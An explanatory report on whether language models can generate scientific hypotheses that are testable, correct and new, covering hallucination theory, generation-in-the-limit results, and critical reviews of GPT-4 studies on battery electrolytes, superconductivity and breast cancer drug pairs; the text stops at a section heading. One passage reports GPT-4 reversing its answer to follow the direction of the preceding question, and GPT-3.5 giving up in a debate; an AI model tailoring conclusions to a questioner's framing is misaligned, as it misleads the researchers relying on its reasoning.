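# Can language models produce scientific hypotheses that are both testable and correct?

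## What makes a hypothesis testable, correct and new

A scientific hypothesis is a statement about the world that goes beyond what is established and that evidence could support or refute. Scientists have mostly found hypotheses by reading, talking to colleagues and puzzling over unexpected results. In the past few years, many have also begun to ask language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A researcher who wants to know why a tumour stops responding to a drug can get fifty suggestions within minutes, each with a rationale and a proposed experiment, but running just one of those experiments may take weeks. Early reports described many of the models' suggestions as interesting and a large share as wrong. How much the errors matter depends on how common they are and on how well the researchers would have done without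 the models.

Attempts to find hypotheses systematically are older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to blood viscosity and others linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome (attacks in which the fingers lose their blood supply), but no paper connected fish oil to Raynaud's. He proposed that fish oil might help. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the landmark case of literature-based discovery, the search for unnoticed links between published findings. Later programs automated the search for linking concepts such as blood viscosity. The robot Adam, whose history is recounted in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), also tested its hypotheses. It represented rival hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic, selected experiments that would distinguish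 between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

Adam's hypotheses had to fit its logic, and its design included experiments to distinguish between them. A language model can write a hypothesis about anything in ordinary prose, but the way it writes doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis is testable, correct or new.

### From the next word to a hypothesis

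A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

log D(t₁ … tₘ) = log D(t₁) + log D(t₂ | t₁) + … + log D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Here D is the model's probability distribution and the bar means "given". The program writes by drawing one token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Because the draw is partly random, the same question can yield a different hypothesis on each run, which makes it easy to generate many.

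The equation also means that any program that predicts text can generate it, although a good prediction may not be a true statement. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. The sentence is an excellent prediction of what people write, but it is almost certainly false if made up about a random person.

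Still, plausible text and plausible science overlap. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) took published papers and gave a model each paper's background and research question. It then measured how surprising the model found each of sixteen candidate hypotheses, the paper's own and fifteen plausible distractors, and counted the least surprising as the model's choice. This method beat the more common one of prompting an LLM judge, a language model asked to rate or rank hypotheses in place of a human expert. But the test rewards agreement with the paper's hypothesis, and a model could do well on it by having learned how scientists argue.

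Most current systems add something to the bare model. They may retrieve relevant papers and place them in the prompt, or consult a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on pairs of background and hypothesis taken from the literature. Alkan and colleagues describe systems in which several copies of a model take different roles, such as analyst, scientist and critic. King describes Google's Co-Scientist as using many such agents to generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that carry out stages of research on a hypothesis a person supplied from systems that both form and test the hypothesis.

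Retrieval gives the model evidence that may not have been in its training data. The value of the critics is harder to judge. If every agent is the same model with different instructions, they all have the same gaps, and agreement among five of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent scientists.

### Three properties that come apart

The rating instructions in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) separate three qualities that people often conflate when they praise a hypothesis. A novel hypothesis introduces new and interesting ideas. A feasible one has measurable and testable relations between its variables. A probable one is believable given existing knowledge or internal logic, and the instructions add that a likely true hypothesis "should be intuitive". This wording is in tension with novelty, since a surprising claim is seldom intuitive.

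In this report, a hypothesis is testable if it is precise enough that a feasible experiment or analysis could show it to be false. It is correct if it passes whatever test a given study used, a property many papers call validity. It is new if nobody has already stated or expected it. A hypothesis can have any two of these properties without the third.

"Metformin lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes" is testable and correct, but doctors already know it. A model that produced only claims like this would always be correct, but it wouldn't help scientists learn anything new.

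Around 1700, chemists proposed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. The idea was new, and anyone with a balance could test it. It implied that iron filings should get lighter as they burn, but they get heavier. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), the philosopher Karl Popper lists Lavoisier's experiments on this among the important discoveries that came from refuting a theory.

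A claim can be correct and new but untestable. Either "the last Tyrannosaurus to die was female" or "the last Tyrannosaurus to die was male" is true, but nobody has established which, and no feasible study could. Claims like this never appear in a study's results, either as successes or as failures.

Untestable hypotheses from a language model are usually vague, such as a claim that protein A "may modulate" process B "in a context-dependent manner". Hardly any result could contradict such a claim. Popper had the same complaint about psychoanalysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought it was compatible with every conceivable human behaviour. He wanted scientists to decide beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

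Vagueness is fairly easy to fix. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) used an LLM judge to score hypotheses for falsifiability from 1 to 10, with high scores for those that named a setting, a baseline, an expected observation and a plan for evaluating it. Every system compared scored between 7.7 and 7.9 because the prompt made each one fill in a form with seven fields. A completed form doesn't prove that a laboratory could run the experiment, but it suggests that testable wording is easier to obtain than correctness or novelty, which a template can't provide.

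Whether a hypothesis counts as correct or new also depends on how it is checked and by whom. A compound that kills cells in a dish may still fail the next test. A claim may be missing from the literature because nobody thought of it or because everyone in the field considered it too obvious to publish. Both kinds of claim look novel in a literature search, but an expert would find only the first surprising.

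### Counting hits

Suppose a model proposes 200 yeast genes that might affect how well the cells survive heat. Biologists read the list and choose 20 to test, a step called expert selection. They delete each gene in turn, and survival changes in 5 cases. The hit rate, the share of checked hypotheses found correct, is 5/20, or 25%. Machine-learning papers call this precision. The error rate is one minus the hit rate, here 75%.

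Neither figure covers the 180 untested genes. The biologists presumably tested the ones they thought most promising, so the hit rate for the whole list could well be lower. The sample is also small, and with 5 hits in 20, the usual 95% confidence interval for the long-run hit rate is about 9% to 49%.

Whether 25% is good depends on the base rate, which is the hit rate for hypotheses of the same kind chosen without the model. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen genes were hits, the base rate would be 10%, and the model and the biologists together would have done two and a half times better than chance. But if the biologists had used their own knowledge to choose 20 genes without seeing the model's list, and 5 had been hits, the base rate would be 25%. The model would then have added nothing, even though its error rate is the same in both cases. A comparison with random choice is easier to run, but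 it makes the model look better than a comparison with the biologists' own choices.

Each hypothesis has its own prior probability, which is how likely it is to be correct before anyone tests it. Suppose the biologists had given 5 of their 20 genes a 50% chance and the other 15 a 10% chance. They should then have expected 5 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.1 = 4 hits, so getting 5 would not be surprising. The same hit rate would be much more interesting if 4 of the 5 hits came from the genes they had rated at 10%, where they expected only 1.5.

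### Why new claims fail more often

The validity–novelty trade-off is the tendency of more novel hypotheses to be correct less often. There are reasons to expect it even without data, and several groups have measured it. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026), for example, prompting for novelty produced riskier theories.

One comes from Popper. Let a be "it will rain on Friday" and b "it will be fine on Saturday". The joint claim ab has at least as much content as either part, and it is at most as probable as either part:

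Ct(a) ≤ Ct(ab) ≥ Ct(b), while p(a) ≥ p(ab) ≤ p(b)

Hypotheses in biology are often joint claims of this sort. For example, a hypothesis might be that a drug blocks a certain enzyme, that blocking the enzyme stops a tumour from growing, and that healthy cells are unharmed. If the first part has a probability of 0.4, the second has a probability of 0.5 given the first, and the third has a probability of 0.3 given both, then the whole hypothesis has a probability of only 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06, even though no part of it is far-fetched.

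A study that tests only whether the drug blocks the enzyme would confirm, on average, 40% of such proposals, while a study that tests the full chain would confirm 6%, even if the hypotheses were identical. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing how much of each claim the test covered.

Popper argued that if science aims at theories that tell us more, it cannot also aim at theories that are probable, a conclusion he admitted many people found paradoxical. Newton's theory covered everything Kepler's and Galileo's had and more, so it could be wrong in more ways, and that made it the better theory once it had survived severe tests. Low probability is not a merit by itself, since anyone can make an improbable claim by stringing guesses together.

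Content also differs from novelty. A textbook has enormous content, nearly all of it true and already known. Popper linked the two by arguing that, relative to what people already know, a statement is improbable to the degree that it adds new information. His inequality only compares a claim with its own parts, so it does not rank unrelated hypotheses. A new claim can be quite likely to be true if it is modest enough, such as the claim that a freshly made compound will dissolve in alcohol.

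A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Suppose experts are calibrated about hypotheses in their field, and a claim counts as surprising if they give it a 10% chance. Then one in ten surprising claims is true, even if the claims are unrelated to each other. A model that picks among them using only what the experts have already taken into account will also be right one time in ten, however fluent its reasons. To do better, it needs information that the experts lack or have failed to use.

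That is possible because calibration is a weak requirement. As Kalai and Vempala point out, a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated. Suppose experts rate each of 100 hypotheses at 10%. Someone who had read the right papers in a neighbouring field might see that 10 of them have a 55% chance and the other 90 only 5%. The expected number of correct hypotheses is 5.5 + 4.5 = 10, so the experts' figure is right on average. But a model that could identify those 10 would be right more than half the time on claims the experts thought unlikely. Swanson's fish oil proposal rested on this sort of advantage, and a program trained on the literature of every field might plausibly have it more often than a specialist does.

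The assumption can also fail if experts underrate unfamiliar ideas. Claims they give a 10% chance of being true might then hold 20% of the time, and a model could look insightful just by proposing ideas they dismiss. To tell whether the model has insight or the experts underrate such ideas, a study has to record the experts' probabilities before the tests and check them against the results for a broad set of claims, including some that the model did not pick.

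### What the theorems about language models cover

Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on how often a calibrated language model hallucinates, meaning that it produces plausible falsehoods. They assume that the training documents contain no errors, that each states at most one fact, and that there is no prompt. The facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, so no rule lets anyone work out a missing one. With high probability, the hallucination rate is then at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. The share seen once estimates how much is still unseen. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about that much probability, and most of those statements are false, since each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025)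 gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of them. The paper extends the bound to prompts and to models that may answer "I don't know". It also stresses that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to predict text, since a system could always decline to answer. The bound does not cover facts that follow from learnable rules. Whether an untested hypothesis is more like one of these or more like an arbitrary fact differs from field to field, and the theorem cannot settle it.

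The other line of research concerns validity and breadth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied a game in which an adversary picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a countable list and reveals its members one by one. The generator receives only these valid examples and gets no feedback on its own outputs. They proved that some generator always ends up producing only valid, unseen strings, though these may come from an ever thinner part of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for most interesting lists no next-token generator can avoid invalid strings and still cover every unseen valid one. Doing both becomes possible if the generator also receives examples of invalid strings. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*,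 showed that valid examples alone are enough for partial coverage, with a generator that always covers a positive share of the language. They later raised the guarantee to one half, which is the best possible in general because the adversary can reveal roughly the other half first. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, then required good coverage in every large region of the language. Under that stricter measure, the best guarantee can be anything from zero to one half, depending on the list.

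Breadth here means how much of the valid set a generator's outputs cover together. It differs from scientific novelty, which belongs to a single claim and depends on what people already know or expect. In the game, a string counts as new if it has not appeared before, so a program that listed the boiling points of slightly different salt solutions could produce new valid strings forever without surprising a chemist. A program that produced one correct and unexpected hypothesis a year would be useful to any laboratory, even though it would have almost no breadth.

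## GPT-4 in materials science and quantum physics, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within months eight researchers, seven of them at MIT, had published their conversations with it about batteries, magnetism and quantum sensors. In *Can ChatGPT be used to generate scientific hypotheses?*, Park, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) found the model "knowledgeable, frequently wrong, and interesting to talk to", much like a professor or a colleague. They report in the abstract that GPT-4 had a high error rate but produced interesting and testable hypotheses. Neither judgment rested on an experiment. Several generations of models have since replaced GPT-4, so its specific mistakes are now mainly of historical interest.

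### What counted as interesting

In this study, a hypothesis counted as genuinely interesting if the conversation motivated an experienced practitioner to start a new experiment, simulation or theoretical study, despite the time and money required. It also had to point in a direction the practitioner "cannot think of doing before". The prompts asked for hypotheses that were really novel, important and fairly easy to validate or falsify.

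Willingness to spend money is stronger evidence of a scientist's confidence in an idea than praise, since few scientists will pay to test an idea they expect to fail. But Park and colleagues only had to feel motivated, and their definition doesn't require the hypothesis to be correct. It also ties novelty to one person's knowledge, so two physicists could disagree about whether the same hypothesis is new. In the journal version, a Perspective article published online in September 2023, Park and colleagues dropped the words about directions the practitioner could not think of, so an idea the practitioner already had in mind would qualify.

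The researchers also required that GPT-4 not mirror the person prompting it or copy earlier text word for word. To check for mirroring, they read the transcripts and found the answers much richer and more specific than the questions. To check for copying, they searched the literature as best they could, but acknowledged that this was harder. The answers resembled current academic trends, "sometimes to an uncanny degree". Neither check is strict, because an answer could pass the first by adding detail to a direction the questioner chose, and pass the second by paraphrasing a known idea.

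### Battery electrolytes

An electrolyte is the liquid that carries ions between a battery's electrodes. The researchers wanted one for a cell with a lithium-metal anode and a nickel-rich cathode called NCM811, a combination that stores a lot of energy but degrades most liquids. GPT-4 first suggested carbonate solvents, the standard choice, which the researchers considered flammable and not stable enough. They then told it that recent research had found fluorinated ethers and sulfonamides to be stable, and asked for completely new molecules. GPT-4 suggested variations on those two families, named five candidates and wrote a plan for screening them with robots.

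The hint given to GPT-4 was close to earlier work by two of the eight authors, Sipei Li and Ju Li. Their 2021 paper with Xue, Huang and colleagues, *Ultra-high-voltage Ni-rich layered cathodes in practical Li metal batteries*, reported that a sulfonamide-based electrolyte let cells of this type keep more than 88% of their capacity for 90 cycles at 4.7 volts. GPT-4 did more than repeat the prompt, but these two authors had already followed at least half of the direction it elaborated.

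The researchers next asked GPT-4 for a design principle that nobody had considered. It proposed "dual-functional" molecules, with an extra chemical group to improve the interaction with the lithium salt and the stability at both electrodes. In three of its five examples, the extra group was a hydroxyl. The researchers objected that hydroxyls react with both electrodes, and GPT-4 switched to amines. They rejected amines too, saying that amines, like hydroxyls, are protic, meaning that they can give up a hydrogen ion. GPT-4 then suggested ester, sulfone, nitrile, ether and siloxane groups. The researchers found these "seemingly legitimate" and counted the conversation as a success because some of them now wanted to test the predictions in the laboratory.

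The transcript contains other mistakes not covered in their commentary. The names of four of the first five molecules include a trifluoroethyl or trifluoroethoxy group, which has three fluorine atoms, but the formulas beside them show groups with five. A chemist would therefore make different compounds depending on whether they followed the names or the formulas. In the final list, the nitrile example still has a hydrogen on its sulfonamide nitrogen, so it is protic after all. The other four examples contain an unspecified group R, so each describes a family of molecules, and a laboratory would have to choose one to make before testing.

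A separate conversation produced a more precise proposal. GPT-4, in the role of a battery expert, suggested a ceramic electrolyte with more of an added element near the electrodes and less in the middle. It named a material, called for uniformly doped samples as controls and stated what result would count as validation. Park and colleagues then had it alternate between a second expert refuting the idea and the first expert replying. Every round repeated the same five objections, which included manufacturing cost and unwanted side reactions. Park and colleagues thought such exchanges could help researchers whose experiments are expensive. The exchanges may well produce a useful list of risks, but GPT-4 argued both sides on instruction, so the debate gives no reason to believe either one. The older GPT-3.5 gave up in one such debate the first time it was asked to answer the objections.

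### Superconductivity from magnetic ripples

In a superconductor, electrons pair up and carry current without resistance. Vibrations of the crystal usually bind the pairs, but magnons, ripples in a material's magnetic order, might also bind them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for hypotheses about magnons in magnetic topological materials, whose surfaces or edges can conduct in unusually robust ways, it listed magnon-mediated superconductivity among five ideas. The researchers had never thought of this idea and had not known that magnons could mediate superconductivity, so they judged that the conversation exceeded their criterion.

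Specialists had been working on the idea for years. *Magnon-induced superconductivity in a topological insulator coupled to ferro- and antiferromagnetic insulators* (Hugdal, Rex and colleagues, 2018) calculated that magnetic fluctuations could make electrons attract each other on the surface of a topological insulator placed against a magnetic one. *Magnon-mediated superconductivity on the surface of a topological insulator* (Erlandsen, Brataas and Sudbø, 2019) refined the analysis and credited another group with an earlier prediction. Both papers appeared before GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021. They propose the same mechanism as GPT-4, though for two materials in contact rather than for magnetic topological materials in general. GPT-4 itself introduced its list by remarking that several hypotheses on the subject existed. Pointing researchers to related literature is useful,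 but a well-read colleague could have done the same.

Park and colleagues then asked GPT-4 three times whether this kind of superconductivity is stronger or weaker in magnetic topological materials. Just before the first attempt, they had asked why it might be weaker, and GPT-4 answered "weaker". Before the second, they had asked why it might be stronger, and GPT-4 answered that it could be either, depending on the material and conditions. Before the third, they again asked why it might be stronger, and GPT-4 answered that it could be stronger, with a general appeal to the scientific literature. They concluded that the preceding exchange had biased each answer and that people must curate the model's output. They also suspected that GPT-4 had connected some concepts only because their names were similar. Someone who asked only once would have seen a reasoned hypothesis and no sign that its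 direction depended on the previous question.

The answer "either" is also the hardest to refute. Erlandsen and colleagues made a more specific prediction about antiferromagnets, in which neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. They calculated that the magnons should produce a much stronger interaction between electrons than an ordinary ferromagnet's magnons would if only one of the two sets of spins touches the topological insulator.

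### Diamond sensors

Some diamonds contain defects in which a nitrogen atom sits beside an empty site in the crystal. The light from these defects changes with nearby magnetic fields, so physicists use them as tiny sensors. GPT-4's first two hypotheses about them concerned better sensitivity and sharper spatial resolution, which were already common goals in the field. The next two, on hybrid quantum systems and error correction, were less studied. The last was about quantum communication rather than sensing. Based on this one list, the researchers suggested looking in the middle of such lists for inspiring but neglected ideas.

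They found the experimental procedures too general to be much use in a real laboratory, and noted that other groups had already demonstrated or were exploring similar ideas. They rated the conversation as borderline. They thought one protocol, for detecting nitric oxide, might inspire future work. It called for coating the diamond with a dye that glows in response to the gas, but the dye would then detect the gas and the diamond would supply at most a reference signal.

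### Mutation and error

Park and colleagues compared GPT-4's errors to the damage that cosmic rays do to DNA. Radiation breaks DNA strands and causes cancer, but it also produces mutations, which evolution depends on. They suggested that GPT-4 similarly mixes disciplines and "mutates" the meaning of concepts, producing obvious mistakes along with statements that they could not "refute out of hand". They considered its variations less random than those of radiation because the prompt guides them, but still thought that it proposed hypotheses boldly or even recklessly, with little ability to distinguish which were reasonable.

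They also proposed that creativity might necessarily involve errors, even obvious ones. They argued that no scientist is infallible and that even a notion as intuitive as Newton's concept of time fails outside the range where it applies. Science works despite such errors because experiments, debate and adversarial review filter them out over time.

Newton's example shows that ideas everyone accepts can be wrong, but not that making mistakes helps anyone find new ones. The argument also conflates two kinds of error. Some false hypotheses are unavoidable unless one proposes only safe ideas, but a formula that does not match its name is a blunder that contributes nothing to the idea. The mistake about hydroxyl groups is somewhere in between. It led to a better list, but only because chemists caught it, and the dual-functional principle did not depend on it.

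Park and colleagues hoped that later models would make fewer factual errors without losing creativity, which would be impossible if creativity needed errors of that kind. Someone could test whether it does by comparing hypotheses from models that differ in how often they get facts wrong but are otherwise alike. Park and colleagues offered the mutation comparison only as an analogy and did not test it.

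### A high error rate without a count

Park and colleagues report catching "a number of obvious factual and conceptual errors" in what GPT-4 wrote during the conversations, but they do not say how many errors they found or how many statements they checked. They also did not run the tests needed to measure what share of its hypotheses are false. Laboratory hit rates for GPT-4 come from another study, on drug pairs for breast cancer.

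The researchers also wrote the prompts, steered the conversations, corrected the answers and judged the results. They did not compare GPT-4's suggestions with those of other people, such as a graduate student who had spent an afternoon on the same questions. They also missed an error when they asked how lasers can cool a solid. GPT-4 attributed the cooling to a structural change in the material, and the researchers commented that its answer had the ingredients for a proper understanding of the principle. The solid actually cools because it emits light of slightly higher energy than it absorbs, and so loses heat.

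The journal version acknowledged that good metrics would take substantial effort, and sketched one. It would extract the main hypotheses from papers published after September 2021, which GPT-4 would not have seen in training because of the date. It would then compare the model's hypotheses with these using cosine similarity, a score for how alike two texts are in a numerical representation. But the score would reward agreement with the published papers rather than truth. It could also rate two sentences as nearly identical when one contains "stronger" and the other "weaker", a distinction on which GPT-4 wavered.

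### Later laboratory work

The group does not appear to have published a laboratory test of the molecules from these conversations. Four of the eight authors later helped to build CRESt, a platform that combines models, robots and a statistical method for choosing the next experiment. According to MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments*, CRESt explored more than 900 chemistries, ran 3,500 electrochemical tests and found a fuel cell catalyst with 9.3 times the power density per dollar of pure palladium. That result is impressive, but it concerns a different problem, and the best of more than 900 chemistries doesn't show how often the platform's suggestions succeed.

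A closer comparison comes from work on the same kind of cell with much newer models. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop discovery of fluorinated electrolyte additives for high-voltage lithium-metal batteries*, had five models, including GPT-5.5, rank about 21,000 fluorinated molecules as additives to a standard electrolyte. Five battery researchers rated the top candidates without knowing which model had nominated each one. The team then tested three that it could buy, added the results and its own interpretation to the prompt, and tested six more from the new nominations. After 80 cycles at 4.7 volts, one of the first three additives and five of the next six kept at least 60% of the cell's capacity (median over three concentrations). The electrolyte without additives kept 11.3%.

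The models and experts together got six hits out of nine by choosing additives from a library rather than inventing molecules. Yin and colleagues tested no additives that the experts had picked unaided, so the experts' success rate without the models is unknown. The apparent benefit of feedback is also uncertain. If six hits and three misses were split at random into groups of six and three, the larger group would get at least five of the hits 19 times in 84, or about 23% of the time.

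The team also asked the models to predict how the nine additives would behave before seeing the measurements. The models predicted that every additive would be at least as common around lithium ions as in the rest of the liquid, but simulations showed that most were scarcer there. Yet their ranking of how much each additive would improve lithium recovery correlated at 0.69 with the measurements, compared with 0.18 for an orbital energy that chemists often use for screening. Nine molecules are too few for a firm conclusion, and the models did no better than a trivial guess at sorting the additives into classes on the same measure. Still, a model can apparently rank molecules fairly well while getting part of the chemistry wrong, so finding mistakes in the 2023 transcripts is a poor substitute for testing the molecules that GPT-4 proposed.

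## Drug pairs for breast cancer proposed by GPT-4 and tested in cells

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for pairs of existing drugs that might kill breast cancer cells. They tested 12 pairs in the laboratory, gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and tested four more. GPT-4's hit rate is weak evidence of how well current models would do, but any model's hit rate would be hard to interpret for the same reasons.

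### The twelve pairs

The researchers asked GPT-4 for new drug combinations that would strongly affect MCF7, a line of breast cancer cells that laboratories have used for more than 40 years, while sparing MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. If possible, the combinations were to be synergistic, meaning that the drugs have a greater effect together than apart. The drugs had to be affordable, accessible and preferably approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and at least one in each pair had to be a non-cancer drug. GPT-4 suggested no cancer drugs, which the researchers thought might mean it had misread the instructions.

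The table lists the pairs with GPT-4's explanations in shortened form. The last column gives each pair's synergy score in MCF7 cells.

| Pair | Usual uses | GPT-4's explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole + atenolol | Fungal infections; high blood pressure | Damaged cell membranes; less stress signalling | 4.83 |
| Disulfiram + simvastatin | Alcoholism; high cholesterol | Oxidative stress; disrupted membrane regions | 3.29 |
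| Dipyridamole + mebendazole | Blood clots; worms | More of the signalling molecule cAMP; halted cell division | 2.49 |
| Furosemide + mebendazole | Fluid retention; worms | Less sodium reabsorption; halted cell division | 0.72 |
| Disulfiram + hydroxychloroquine | Alcoholism; malaria | Oxidative stress; impaired recycling of cell parts | 0.60 |
| Acarbose + itraconazole | Diabetes; fungal infections | Glucose deprivation; damaged cell membranes | −1.36 |
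| Disulfiram + sildenafil | Alcoholism; erectile dysfunction | Oxidative stress; more of the signalling molecule cGMP | −1.63 |
| Allopurinol + chloroquine | Gout; malaria | Less uric acid; impaired recycling of cell parts | −1.87 |
| Celecoxib + quinacrine | Pain; malaria | Less inflammation; impaired recycling of cell parts | −2.21 |
| Memantine + niclosamide | Alzheimer's disease; worms | Less overstimulation by glutamate; energy depletion | −2.61 |
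| Cimetidine + disulfiram | Stomach acid; alcoholism | Less gastric acid; oxidative stress | −3.06 |
| Atorvastatin + metronidazole | High cholesterol; bacterial infections | Disrupted membrane regions; DNA damage | −4.84 |

The researchers counted a pair as novel if they could not find it in the cancer literature. They searched databases such as PubMed and Google Scholar and found none of the 12 pairs, although other scientists had already tried several of the individual drugs on MCF7. This standard is easy to meet because the 19 drugs in the table can form 171 pairs, and nobody has had a reason to write about most of them. The researchers did not ask cancer biologists which pairs they found surprising.

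GPT-4 also chose the controls. The positive controls were two pairs of breast cancer drugs, doxorubicin with cyclophosphamide and fulvestrant with palbociclib. The negative controls were allopurinol with omeprazole (a stomach drug) and a pair of antihistamines. GPT-4's justification for the allopurinol pair was that neither drug affects anything relevant to MCF7, yet allopurinol is also in one of its 12 hypotheses. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues concede that it might have been wiser to choose the controls themselves.

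### How the synergy score works

A robot dispensed each pair at many combinations of doses, and after 48 hours the researchers measured how many cells were still alive. For each combination of doses, the highest-single-agent score is the effect of the pair minus the effect of the better drug alone:

score = E₁₂ − max(E₁, E₂)

Suppose drug A alone kills 30% of the cells, drug B alone kills 40%, and the two together kill 50%. The score at those doses is 50 − 40 = 10. A pair's overall score is the average over all dose combinations, so a pair that scores 10 at a quarter of them and 0 at the rest has an overall score of 2.5.

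This standard is lenient. If A and B worked independently, B would kill 40% of the cells and A would kill 30% of the remaining 60%, for a total of 58%. The same pair falls 8 points short of this expectation, known as Bliss independence. The Sanger Institute's *MatrixExplorer Documentation* warns that the highest-single-agent model cannot distinguish additive effects from synergistic ones. Even a drug paired with itself would usually score above zero, because a double dose kills more cells than a single one.

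Abdel-Rehim and colleagues calculated the scores with a free web program. Its developers, Ianevski, Giri and Aittokallio, worry in *SynergyFinder 3.0* (2022) that users will favour whichever synergy model best supports their hypothesis. They give an example of a pair that looks moderately to strongly synergistic by the highest-single-agent score but strongly antagonistic by a consensus of stricter models. They recommend checking every top pair against the consensus, but Abdel-Rehim and colleagues report only the highest-single-agent score.

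The score also measures what the second drug adds rather than how many cells die. A drug that kills most of the cells by itself leaves little for a second drug to add, so a pair that kills few cells can easily score higher than a pair that kills many. Doxorubicin alone halved the number of living MCF7 cells at 0.3 micromolar, while neither itraconazole nor atenolol alone did so even at 25 micromolar. The scores therefore cannot show that three of the 12 pairs "worked better than current breast cancer drugs", as the University of Cambridge announced.

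### None, three or nine hits out of twelve

The researchers counted three pairs from the first round as successes because they scored above both positive controls. The better control, doxorubicin with cyclophosphamide, scored 1.02. But cyclophosphamide does almost nothing until liver enzymes activate it, and it had no significant effect on MCF7 by itself in this experiment. Doctors prescribe the other control, fulvestrant with palbociclib, for breast cancer, but it scored −2.59, which makes it a poor benchmark here. Palbociclib mainly stops cells from dividing, which a 48-hour test might barely register.

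Other thresholds are just as defensible. In the first preprint, *Scientific Hypothesis Generation by a Large Language Model* (2024), Abdel-Rehim and colleagues described scores above 10 as likely synergy and scores between −10 and 10 as additive. They also acknowledged that no pair had reached 10, which the text of the journal article does not mention. *MGAE-DC*, a paper on predicting synergy from large databases, uses a cut-off of 3.87 for the same type of score.

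| Threshold | Pairs above it | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (first preprint's level for likely synergy) | 0 of 12 | 0% |
| 3.87 (*MGAE-DC*) | 1 of 12 | 8% |
| 1.02 (better positive control) | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| 0 (any gain over the better drug) | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| −2.59 (worse positive control) | 9 of 12 | 75% |

*MGAE-DC* also counts pairs scoring below −3.02 as antagonistic, meaning that the two drugs interfere with each other. Two of GPT-4's pairs score below that, so by those cut-offs it proposed more antagonistic pairs than synergistic ones. Even with the threshold fixed at zero, 5 hits in 12 is compatible with a long-run hit rate between about 15% and 72%.

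The researchers ran the first screen only once, so measurement error adds to the uncertainty. Drugs that do nothing to the cells should score close to zero, but the two antihistamines scored −9.25. Either they protected the cells or the measurement was off by about nine points, while the best of the 12 pairs scored less than five. However, random error tends to lower the scores, because the formula subtracts the larger of two noisy measurements, so fewer than half of all inert pairs should score above zero by chance.

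The prompt also asked GPT-4 for drug pairs that would spare healthy cells. To check this, the researchers subtracted each pair's synergy score in healthy cells (MCF10A) from its score in cancer cells (MCF7). They report a higher score in the cancer cells for eight of the 12 pairs, but the published figures show seven, and the eighth seems to be the doxorubicin control. The difference in scores doesn't measure how many healthy cells survived. Niclosamide alone was more than ten times as potent against the healthy cells as against the cancer cells, so it was a bad choice for sparing healthy cells, whichever drug it was paired with.

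### The second round

The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for new pairs from the same set of drugs, now including those in the positive controls. They tested four: disulfiram with fulvestrant (1.81), disulfiram with quinacrine (1.53), mebendazole with quinacrine (0.56) and disulfiram with mebendazole (−2.49). In the first preprint, they write that they "selected" these four, so GPT-4 may have proposed more.

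The increase from five positive scores out of 12 to three out of four could be due to chance. If eight positive and eight negative scores were split at random into groups of 12 and four, the smaller group would contain at least three of the positive ones 28% of the time. The new scores were also modest, all lower than the best three from the first round. And the task had become easier, because GPT-4 now had information on which drugs were toxic to MCF7. Its explanations for all three disulfiram pairs included the fact that disulfiram had been the most toxic drug. The researchers did not test whether GPT-4 did better than the simple rule of combining the most toxic drugs, which a biologist could have followed.

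In the second round, the researchers tested each of these pairs at least three times, along with three pairs from the first round. The score for disulfiram with simvastatin rose from 3.29 to 4.75, dipyridamole with mebendazole fell from 2.49 to 1.10, and disulfiram with hydroxychloroquine rose from 0.60 to 1.08. All three scores stayed positive, which is evidence that these pairs work slightly better than the stronger drug in each pair alone. The difference between scores in cancer cells and healthy cells was less stable. Disulfiram with hydroxychloroquine had scored 3.51 points higher in the cancer cells than in the healthy ones, but scored 1.86 points lower when the test was repeated. The researchers did not repeat the pair with the highest score, itraconazole with atenolol, so that result comes from a single run.

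The paper also reports the average score in the best three-by-three block of doses for each pair. By this measure, disulfiram with simvastatin reached 10.58, the only score above 10 in the study. But picking the best block after seeing the results inflates every pair's score. Even disulfiram with mebendazole, which scored −2.49 overall, has a block that averages 0.13.

Finally, the researchers asked for a third set of pairs, which they did not test. One of the three suggestions, celecoxib with quinacrine, had already failed in the first round, and they describe GPT-4 as having "forgotten" it. As a remedy, the first preprint suggests including all earlier proposals and results in every prompt.

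### Right predictions with wrong reasons

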